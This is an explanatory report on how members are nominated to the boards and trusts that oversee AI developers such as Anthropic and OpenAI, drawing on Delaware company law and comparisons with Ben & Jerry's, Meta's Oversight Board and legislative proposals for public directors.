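# Independent nomination of members to boards that oversee AI developers

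## How people get onto boards that oversee AI developers

AI developers are companies that build and train AI systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Like other companies, each has a board of directors, a small group that can overrule or replace the chief executive. Some developers also answer to a second body, such as a trust or a charitable foundation, and some have set up panels of outside experts. All of these bodies can check a company that is under commercial pressure to release a risky system early. How well they do so depends partly on who their members are, which depends on who nominated them.

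Nomination means proposing a person to those who will choose the board's members. It is a separate step from the choice, and often the more important one. In this report, nomination is independent when neither the company's managers nor the sitting board selects or controls the nominator.

Much of the vocabulary comes from company law, particularly that of Delaware, the US state where both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are incorporated.

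### Shares, votes and the ballot

A company divides its ownership into shares. Its charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) founds the company and sets rules for shareholders, and its bylaws fill in the procedure. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter gives each share one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Technology founders often use that exception to give themselves shares with extra votes. An elector is any person, fund, firm or body entitled to vote on who fills a board seat, so in an ordinary company the shareholders are the electors.

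Shareholders elect directors at the annual meeting. If a company goes 13 months without one, any shareholder or director can ask a Delaware court to order it. Few shareholders attend in person. Most vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their votes as instructed. They can do this by mail, by telephone or online, according to an investor guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator. The company normally prepares and sends out the proxy card, the ballot shareholders fill in, so the sitting board's candidates are listed automatically. An outsider's candidates are listed only if there is a contested election or the company has proxy access, a right for qualifying shareholders to have their candidates included in the company's voting materials.

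A board usually leaves the search for candidates to a nominating committee, a few directors who recommend names to the rest. US stock exchanges typically require the committee's members to be independent, but there are exemptions. According to Reuters' October 2026 report *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

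Delaware's default for electing directors is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes win, however few votes they get. Under majority voting, a candidate needs more votes for than against. A director with 30 votes in favor and 70 opposed keeps the seat under plurality voting but loses the election under majority voting. Most large US companies have moved to some form of majority voting, according to the law textbook Open Casebook. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, finds that most US companies overall still use plurality voting, especially small and newly listed ones. The two standards differ less than they seem to because under either one, Glass Lewis notes, a director who fails to win a majority may offer to resign, have the resignation rejected, and stay.

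### Nominating, electing, renewing, removing

Choosing a board involves four separate acts, and different people can control each one.

Nominating produces the list of candidates for a seat. Several electors can then fill the seat by voting, which is an election, or one person or body can choose the member, which is an appointment. Renewing gives a sitting member another term, and removing ends a member's term early.

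Suppose a board has seven seats, all up for election, and its nominating committee puts forward exactly seven candidates. Under plurality voting the top seven win, so every candidate who gets at least one vote is elected. Even if the holders of 90% of the shares prefer an eighth person, they cannot elect someone who is not on the ballot. If the committee began with 20 qualified people, it could have assembled 77,520 different boards of seven, but shareholders could vote only on the one it picked.

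Majority voting improves on this only by letting the electors reject any of the seven candidates. They still cannot choose a replacement, and under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a director stays in office until a successor is elected, the director resigns, or the electors remove them. If the director leaves, the remaining directors can usually fill the vacancy. Either way, the next candidate comes from the same source as the last one. If an eighth candidate stands for the seven seats, the electors decide which candidate loses.

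Electors still limit the nominator's power. A committee that expects many of them to oppose a candidate will quietly drop that candidate, and if one shareholder has most of the votes, the committee is unlikely to propose anyone that shareholder dislikes. The nominator has the most power when the electors are numerous and dispersed and cannot add candidates themselves.

Renewal affects people differently from first selection, because a sitting director has a record on the board and knows that whoever controls the next list of nominees has been watching. By default, a Delaware company's directors face renewal every year. The charter or bylaws can instead divide them into two or three groups with staggered terms, so that a director on a three-group board faces renewal only every third year.

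The holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause. On a board with staggered terms, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter lets one class of shares elect certain directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A company can also assign the powers to appoint and remove directors differently. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* observes that OpenAI's foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors but a non-exclusive right to dismiss them.

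### Four kinds of board

Boards that oversee AI developers differ greatly in what they can require a developer to do, and a well-designed nomination process does little good if the board cannot require anything.

The company's own board of directors has the most direct power. Delaware law puts the business under the board's direction, so the board can delay a release, cancel a training run or replace the chief executive. It acts by simple majority of the directors present, and by default a majority of the seats is a quorum. On a seven-seat board, four directors can therefore hold a valid meeting, and three of them can pass a decision. If all seven attend, it takes four votes.

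Some companies have a separate body that elects directors, typically a trust or foundation holding a special class of shares. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic's trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three seats. The right to elect directors does not include a right to give the company orders, so such a body compels a developer indirectly, by replacing directors or letting them know that it might. This works for lasting disagreements about direction but poorly for urgent decisions. Some bodies have further powers by contract or charter. For example, a committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model.

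An outside panel that advises or reviews usually cannot force a company to do anything. It can publish its opinion, and its members can resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. A company can agree by contract to follow a panel's rulings, as Meta has done with its Oversight Board on whether particular posts stay up. But if the company breaks the contract, a court will more often award money than order the company to comply.

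An industry body governed by member firms gets its power from the firms that join it. It can set standards and inspect, fine or expel members, but only as far as they accepted those terms on joining. A firm that dislikes a ruling can leave, unless the law or its customers require membership. The member firms elect the board. Delaware's default for bodies that have members instead of shareholders is one vote per member and election by plurality, so the smallest firm's vote counts as much as the largest's unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. Because the firms being inspected elect the people in charge of the inspectors, the danger is capture, in which firms control the body meant to oversee them.

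### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors' legal duties may not make up for a poor choice of directors. Directors must inform themselves properly before deciding and put the company's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary Delaware company, they may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this also serves the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

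Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit they exist to promote. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. OpenAI, however, agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the directors of its commercial arm would consider only the mission when dealing with safety and security.

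The balancing rule lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does much less to make them do so. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue over it, and shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

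A Delaware court's July 2026 ruling shows how much discretion this leaves directors. Two lenders to MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that finances students abroad, had agreed to rescue it on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85% and gave them the right to designate seven directors, a majority of the board. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the case. Cooley explains that the shareholders had complained only about money and had never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other two interests they had to balance. When courts defer to directors this much, a company's public mission depends mostly on the judgment of the people on its board.

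### Independent people and independent selectors

Rules about independent directors almost always concern the candidate's own ties to the company, such as working for it, doing business with it or having a close relative in its management. OpenAI's agreement with California is typical. It requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Their own board decides whether they qualify.

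Whether the people who selected the candidate are independent of the company is a different question, and the answers can come apart.

A board member can pass every test of personal independence and still have been chosen for her views. Suppose a retired judge owns no shares in a developer, has never worked in technology and knows nobody at the company. The chief executive has read her book, which argues that courts should defer to technical experts, and suggests her to the nominating committee. Hers is the only name put forward for the seat. She passes every independence test and may well be honest. But the chief executive could have suggested any of a hundred retired judges, and needed no favour or friendship to pick one whose published views were convenient.

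A second effect may begin once she is on the board. In *The Independence Illusion* (2026), Jack Resnick argues that "selection itself creates dependence" because directors owe their seats to management and boards draw on a social circle whose members sponsor and recognise one another. He quotes the legal scholar Victor Brudney's remark that companies rarely appoint independent directors without at least management's prior approval. Resnick's evidence is a series of Delaware cases in which judges reached different conclusions about friendships between directors and the executives they oversee. The cases show that the law treats personal ties unevenly, but they don't measure how directors vote once management has picked them, so the size of the effect is unknown. Resnick also discusses a proposal to seat AI systems as directors because they have no friendships. Delaware requires directors to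 be natural persons, and someone would still have to choose the AI system.

Delaware law treats the right to choose directors as power over a company, but does not count it against the directors chosen. Anyone with the right to install a majority of directors of their own choosing is a controlling stockholder, even if that person owns few shares. Yet under the same section of the Delaware Code, being nominated by someone with a stake in a transaction is not, of itself, evidence that a director is biased about it. The reason is practical. Somebody with an interest in the company nominates nearly every director, so a rule that disqualified them all would leave almost nobody to serve.

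Suppose an engineer left the developer two years ago but still owns several million dollars' worth of its shares, and her husband runs one of its research teams. A group of pension funds with no ties to management nominates her because she understands the systems and has publicly criticised how the company tests them. She would reasonably fail most tests of personal independence, because a decision to hold back a product could cost her household a lot of money. But management did not choose her, and if the funds can nominate her again, management cannot end her time on the board by leaving her off its own list.

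Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can deal with much of the engineer's problem. She can sell the shares, or stay out of decisions that affect her husband's team, much as the lenders' designees at MPower stayed out of the vote on the rescue. These rules don't help with the judge, who has no conflict to declare.

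## Overseers who choose their own successors

In a self-perpetuating body, the current members choose the future members. Hospitals and charities often work this way, since they have no shareholders to elect their boards. For AI developers, this is the main alternative to letting outsiders nominate members. The company gives a small group of respected people power over its board, and that group chooses its own replacements.

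Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body whose members choose their own successors, but neither has a long record. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's got one in 2000, and it has since had a serious conflict with the company's owner.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Public benefit status lets directors weigh the public's interests but leaves them answerable only to investors. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because it expected AI to have unusually large effects on people who never buy from the company or invest in it. So it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it calls "a different kind of stockholder", with places for five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

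The trust elects and removes its directors on Anthropic's board through a special class of stock, Class T. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, writing as the company's outside lawyers, described the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023. The trust would start with one of five board seats, then get a second and a third as time passed or the company raised money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust's share to four.

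Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Sitting trustees have picked the rest, but according to Morley and colleagues, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. When Anthropic announced in 2026 that Ben Bernanke was joining, it still described existing trustees as choosing new ones "in consultation with the company".

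A duty to consult is weaker than a veto, but it lets the chief executive object to a candidate in private. If the trustees then drop that person, outsiders may never find out. Nomination to the trust is not independent, because the sitting members choose all the nominees after hearing from the management they oversee.

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, a company spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023). They do get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, an example that the pseudonymous writer loops took from the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). They can also ask for information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold it to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

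### Who has served, and how long seats stayed empty

Trustees serve one-year terms. Of the first five, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024. Both places were still empty at the end of May 2024. By July 2026 only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original group, and the trust had two vacancies until Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, filled one.

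Another place opened within weeks. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Stubbs's appointment in October brought the trust back to four members. The other three are Shah, Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Cuéllar's place was still vacant.

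Nothing in these reports suggests that Cuéllar did anything improper as a trustee. But a trustee who can move straight into an executive job stands to gain from pleasing management, and a ban on owning shares doesn't remove that incentive. A compulsory waiting period between the two roles would help.

The trustees were slow to fill the company's board as well. Their right to elect a majority took full effect in November 2024, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki. Anthropic did not announce that directors chosen by the trust were a majority until April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust lost that majority about five weeks later, in May, when Jay Kreps, another director it had chosen, stepped down. His seat was still empty when loops described the board on 7 October.

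The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trustees could have restored their majority by naming one director, and nobody else had the right to do so for them.

### How the trust can be amended or overruled

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" for an untested design and said the required supermajority would grow with the trust's power.

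Groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough can also enforce the trust's rules, as can the company. This helps against trustees who break the trust agreement, but not against those who follow it and choose badly.

The required supermajority differs between versions of the charter. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of an earlier version, one of two routes required 85% of the voting power starting in November 2025, so holders of a little more than 15% could have blocked it. Amazon and Google, which are among the largest investors, held no voting shares, according to a 2024 statement by Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel.

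In Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, loops found no way for other shareholders to override the trust. Converting Class T into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several share classes and the trust's own consent. From this, loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must lie in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document investors receive before a public share sale, in late October and listed its shares on 19 November. According to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first confidential draft gave the trust control, and a later draft added a founders' share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. That share does not elect the trust's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule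 the trust. Employees other than the founders hold a class of stock that votes only on limited matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust include the managers it is supposed to check. They may not keep this advantage, since Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the trust keeps its appointment rights if the founders' share ceases to exist while the Class T share remains.

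According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three of its four directors on its own. Other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who could cast the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

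On that account, neither side can fill the deciding seat alone, because the trustees choose whom to propose and the founders can reject any candidate. If they cannot agree on a first appointment, the seat stays empty and the board is again split three to three. If the chief executive's tie-breaking vote survived the listing, a stalemate would favour the founders.

On 22 October, just before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust's governing terms remained undisclosed. loops worried that a second unpublished document, a voting agreement, might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. The trust agreement might also contain further rules on choosing trustees. loops thought that Anthropic might release both documents as part of its listing, but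 argued that it should not wait until then.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit whose directors filled board vacancies themselves. The board later controlled OpenAI's commercial business too, and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) recounts that Microsoft and venture capital firms also pressed for Altman's return, and that many of the employees pressing for it held valuable shares. Altman came back, and most of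 the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Nobody could outvote these directors, but they still lost because the company was worth little without its staff. Directors nominated by outsiders would also have faced the threat of losing the staff, but their nominators might have defended them. A board that picks its own members has no outside nominators to call on when it makes an unpopular decision.

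Accounts of the motive differ. Gioino writes that safety concerns reportedly played a part. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that an independent review instead blamed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked that week whether the same thing could happen there, and Israel told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap she could see it happening, even though the company had made stability a priority.

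In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation's shares but appoints all its directors. Outsiders still have no vote on who sits on the foundation's own board. Gioino reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, selected the board's current members, which would mean that he chose the people who will choose his future overseers. Similarly, Anthropic's board picked the first trustees of the company's trust.

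The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and set conditions. California's agreement preserves the foundation's authority over the company's board, and the foundation's safety committee can halt even models that meet OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

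Apart from Kolter and Christiano, nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when the foundation appoints the company's directors, its members are largely appointing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so much overlap it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". These conditions deal with the foundation's powers and its members' conflicts of interest, but give nobody outside the foundation a right to nominate its directors.

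### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. These directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not easily remove them.

For two decades Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private. Then in 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. According to Gioino, several US states then sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and were down by more than a fifth after six months, though a decline over six months can have many causes.

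In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's directors and gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. It also dismissed the brand's chief executive during a later dispute over politics, and eventually spun off its ice cream business.

The independent board's members chose their own successors, which kept Unilever's candidates off the board but did not stop Unilever from bypassing it. OpenAI's staff similarly bypassed their board when they threatened to leave for Microsoft. If they had left, the directors would have kept their seats, but the company would have had almost no employees.

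### The case for self-selection

Supporters of self-selection can point to trustees' expertise. After a year in the role, a trustee knows what the work requires and can question candidates at length, which thousands of shareholders cannot do. Anthropic says its first search looked for people of strong character who understood the risks and benefits of AI.

People tend to see merit in those who resemble them and to search among people they already know. Anthropic's trust supports this worry only in part. Its four members in late October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics, so the trustees have not simply chosen people from their own professions. But all four had held senior posts at prominent institutions. Unlike Christiano, none was an AI safety researcher, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

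A second advantage is continuity, because trustees whose service overlaps can pass on their understanding of the mission even as investors and executives change. Morley and colleagues add that one-year terms let trustees reevaluate one another frequently, so a poor choice need not last.

A body that chooses its own successors can also drift toward a single point of view. Suppose that five trustees decide everything by simple majority, and three of them come to believe that the company's commercial success is the best measure of its benefit to humanity. As the other two trustees' terms end, the three can replace them with people who agree, and nobody outside can nominate a dissenter. Because terms last only a year, all five trustees could share that view within a year. The trust's actual voting rules may be stricter, which is one reason the unpublished trust agreement matters.

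Anthropic gave the most weight to the argument that trustees should be insulated from investors. A trustee who owns no shares can support a costly delay without losing money, and does not need investors' votes to stay in office.

Trustees who don't answer to investors may not answer to anyone else. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the choice of five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The law binds the trustees to the trust's public purpose, but Morley and colleagues list only the company and groups of large, long-term stockholders as able to enforce it, and all of them have money at stake. The list does not include the people the trust exists to protect. The trustees are also not insulated from management, which they must consult about new members.

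### Who should check the guardians?

Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, think unchecked, self-selected overseers are dangerous even to their own cause. In their 2026 paper, which Gioino describes, they call such overseers guardians, meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a mission.

One argument for making overseers removable is that they can impose enormous losses on a company. Investors and staff will not accept such losses, and they may respond by bypassing the overseers or driving them out. This can leave the mission worse off than if the overseers had done nothing. Overseers whom nobody can remove have too little reason to consider this risk before they act.

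Fried prefers Anthropic's design to OpenAI's for this reason. When he and Reiter wrote, they believed that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried calls this a "kill switch" and expects that investors would seldom have to use it, because trustees who knew about it would push the company somewhat in their preferred direction and back off once investors objected strongly.

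The evidence for this is thin. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and Anthropic's have not been tested. Ben & Jerry's fits the argument well, but OpenAI fits it less well because, if the independent review was right, the directors did not dismiss Altman over safety. Their defeat still led to the departure of the board members who cared most about safety, and leading safety researchers later left the company. Nobody knows what would have happened if the board had kept Altman.

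Critics of the kill switch reply that it defeats the purpose of having guardians. A company needs a trust mainly for decisions that are good for the public but very expensive for investors, and those decisions are the most likely to unite investors against the trust. Few investors would organise if the trust's directors held back a product for a month, but a supermajority might form quickly if they held back the company's main product for two years. Trustees who expected this might never try, so the kill switch could restrain them without being used. Fried values this restraint as protection against reckless guardians, while the critics expect it to stop responsible ones.

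A high threshold partly answers the objection. At 85%, one large shareholder or a few medium-sized ones who believed in the mission could protect the trust from the other shareholders. This protection depends on those shareholders, so it is important to know who has the votes.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, founders and employees now hold the votes, whereas Fried and Reiter defended a check held by investors. Founders and employees are a different sort of check because they build and sell the systems. They may care more about the mission than an investment fund would, but at OpenAI the staff, many of whom held shares, did the most to defeat the overseers. If the trust's directors ever tried to replace Anthropic's chief executive, the company's founders and employees would be judging a dispute to which they were a party.

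Letting outsiders nominate trustees would be a gentler check than a power to remove trustees, because nobody could use it to threaten the whole trust over one unpopular decision. If a body independent of both investors and management could nominate candidates for one or two of the five places, the trustees would have to consider people they had not thought of or had preferred to avoid. But this right would do little in an emergency, and if the sitting trustees still made the final choice, they could reject every outside candidate.

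## Ways for outsiders to put forward candidates

The table lists ways for people outside a company's leadership to put forward board candidates, from least to most binding. They range from a letter to a nominating committee, which binds nobody, to a random draw, which can fill a seat without the board having any say. Shareholders may also be able to nominate candidates on the company's own ballot, but that requires owning stock, and the routes in the table need not require it.

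| Route | Who screens the names | Who can refuse | If nobody comes forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to a nominating committee | The committee | The committee, without giving reasons | The committee uses its own candidates |
| Public call for names | Usually a committee of the board | The committee or the board | The board recruits elsewhere |
| Binding shortlist | The outside body that writes the list | The board can reject individuals but must take someone | The seat stays empty unless the rules provide a fallback |
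| Seat for a named institution | The institution | Nobody, if the person meets the published qualifications | The seat stays empty |
| Seat for a public official to fill | The official's staff | A legislature, if it has to confirm the choice | The seat stays empty, or the last member stays on |
| Lot from a qualified pool | Whoever admits people to the pool | Only the person drawn | The organisers widen the pool |

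An official's seat ranks above an institution's because it is usually established by a statute, which a company cannot repeal. A company that gives a university a seat may be able to take it back by amending the charter.

### Suggestions and public calls

Anyone can write to a board's nominating committee to suggest a candidate. US listed companies must disclose whether their committee has a policy on candidates that shareholders recommend, but the committee doesn't have to interview any of them. A suggestion carries more weight if it comes from a large shareholder whose votes the board will need.

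A public call can reach people a nominating committee would never have thought of. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes internet access and open standards, finds candidates for its board of trustees this way. According to its *Nominations Committee Charter* (2025), a committee publishes the call, reviews applications, interviews people and produces a slate for election. Outsiders supply names, but the committee decides which ones go on the slate, and the board established that committee, according to the society's selection procedures (2026).

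### How Meta's Oversight Board chooses members

The Oversight Board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. Anyone can recommend themselves or someone else as a member through its *Board Member Recommendation Portal*, an online form.

Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), a membership committee of at least three sitting members then reviews the submissions. It works out which regions and kinds of expertise the board will need, interviews candidates with help from staff and sometimes search firms, and draws up a slate. The whole board votes on each candidate. Those who win a majority go to a small group of managers, who appoint or reject them within 30 days.

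The managers therefore make the final decision. They are also the individual trustees of the trust that funds the board. Meta selects these trustees, so people it chose can reject a candidate, although Meta cannot put anyone on the board this way.

Meta used to be more closely involved. It recruited the initial board with the co-chairs, using search firms and recommendations from people who had taken part in a public consultation, according to Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019). The portal was for later rounds. Under Facebook's (2019) original plan, both the company and the public would continue to propose candidates. The Oversight Board (2023) later announced that Meta was withdrawing from the process and that the board would soon be solely responsible for selecting new members.

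The Oversight Board chooses its own new members but accepts recommendations from outsiders. A recommendation can introduce the committee to someone it didn't know, but the committee can still recruit someone else. If the board has no member from one of its seven required regions, it can keep working but must fill the gap within six months.

Members are better protected once they have joined. They serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. The managers can remove them early only for breaking the code of conduct, never for a decision about content. Members of the public can request removal on the same ground.

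Published advice on AI ethics boards, which advise developers or review their work, favours having a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members, and then letting the board choose later ones. A company that kept making the appointments could gradually change the board's direction. The advice also favours letting members be removed only by a special majority and for a serious reason.

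The first appointments matter most, because a bad start can cause a board to be shut down. In 2019 Google announced an outside AI council and closed it about a week later, after protests over two members: the president of a right-wing think tank and the chief executive of a drone company.

The advice mostly compares boards that choose their own members with boards chosen by the company, and boards that choose their own naturally look more independent. The advice lets the public suggest members but not appoint them. A board whose members came from several unrelated institutions might be more independent still.

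### Shortlists, appointed seats and lotteries

With a binding shortlist, the board has to choose from candidates selected by someone else. Missouri fills seats on its highest courts this way. A commission sends the governor three names, and if the governor picks none of them within 60 days, the commission makes the appointment. Without that fallback, a governor who disliked all three could leave the seat empty.

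If a safety organisation gives a developer's board a list of three candidates, the board may have to accept someone it would never have picked, whereas on a list of 50 it can probably find someone friendly to it. An organisation that wants one particular person can also rig a three-name list by adding two candidates whom no board would accept.

Giving an institution its own seat lets it, rather than the board, choose the director. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, fills seats on the Internet Society's board this way. If an institution cannot agree on a name, its seat stays empty, which may suit a company that did not want the director. A deadline would help, after which a second institution could fill the seat.

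Public officials already fill some seats on otherwise private boards. Private banks elect six of the nine directors at each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks, and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors appoints the other three to represent the public. Comsat, a satellite company that Congress created in 1962, is a closer precedent for AI because it was a commercial business built on a new technology. The US president appointed three of its 15 directors with the Senate's consent, and shareholders elected the rest.

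If board members are drawn by lot, a company has no final selector to lobby. Citizens' assemblies draw ordinary people at random to study a question and recommend answers. In Fortune (2023), advocates of these assemblies proposed bringing former members into a global body that governs AI. Ireland and France have held assemblies on national issues, but a company board would probably need a pool of people with some relevant knowledge. If a company got two friendly candidates into a pool of ten, a single draw would have a one in five chance of selecting one of them, whereas a friendly nominating committee could pick one directly. The company would therefore do better to influence the standards for entering the pool, for example by arguing that members need ten years in the industry.

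### Proposals for public and employee directors

The idea of public seats on company boards is much older than today's AI companies. Critics of business were complaining about pollution, bribery and unsafe products when the law professor Christopher Stone published *Where the Law Ends* in 1975. He proposed general public directors for the largest American companies, and special ones with relevant expertise where a company or industry had a particular problem. Normington, who reviewed the book, called it innovative and controversial. *Reflections on Public Interest Directors*, a law review article, described such directors as an idea that "can no longer be ignored", but Congress never made them a general requirement.

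After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then had to take him back, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, called for directors who were independent of the company and represented society's interests (Milmo, *'Guardrails are missing' AI firms need democratic oversight, says top expert*, 2023). Such directors could see what was happening inside a company and act in ways that regulators could not. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* also argued after the crisis that accountability is too important to leave to company-appointed board members.

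In 2026 several American politicians made more detailed proposals. The most elaborate is Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June. It would make large AI companies issue enough new stock to give a public fund half of their equity. With half the votes, the fund could block a shareholder decision that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

A seven-member commission would run the AI sovereign wealth fund that Sen. Bernie Sanders has proposed. The president would nominate the commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. As summarised in *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the bill reserves places for people representing labour, AI safety expertise, privacy and other interests, and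 allows at most four commissioners from one party. The commission would then designate directors at each company. In his article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on the companies' boards.

*First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Michigan Senate campaign, would have the public appoint or elect a majority of directors at companies building the most advanced AI. Those directors could not later work for a major technology company. The plan cites the Federal Reserve as a precedent, although the government appoints only a third of the directors at each regional bank.

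Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, released on 1 October, calls for AI companies' boards to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework is not yet a bill. The independence of these directors would depend largely on who picked them, since a company free to choose its own public-interest advocate could pick someone unlikely to challenge it.

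Employee directors have a longer record. At German companies with more than 2,000 domestic employees, the workforce elects half of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. Shareholders still have an advantage, because the chair has a second vote in a tie and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the board cannot agree on one.

Directors elected by an AI developer's staff would understand its systems and might hear about problems early. But many employees of these companies own valuable shares, so their directors might resist an expensive delay as strongly as investors would. A union representing people whose jobs AI threatens would have different interests. Democratic Intelligence's *AI* (2026) announced a November conference in London on worker voice inside the leading developers, with unions and staff of AI companies on the guest list.

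No leading US developer appears to have adopted any of these proposals. The companies have instead asked the public for opinions. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic and a partner collected principles for its model from about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and that Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Neither project gave participants a board seat or a vote on who should have one.

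A law could force companies to accept outside nominations. In June, Roll Call (2026) described the Sanders bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it. A veto is not certain, because Trump's administration has itself taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*.

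### Whom a nominated director works for

The law treats a director whom a union put forward like any other director, not as the union's representative. She owes her duties to the company and its shareholders, so if she thinks a decision is right for the company, she should vote for it even if the union objects. At a public benefit corporation she can give more weight to workers and the public, but she still has to use her own judgment.

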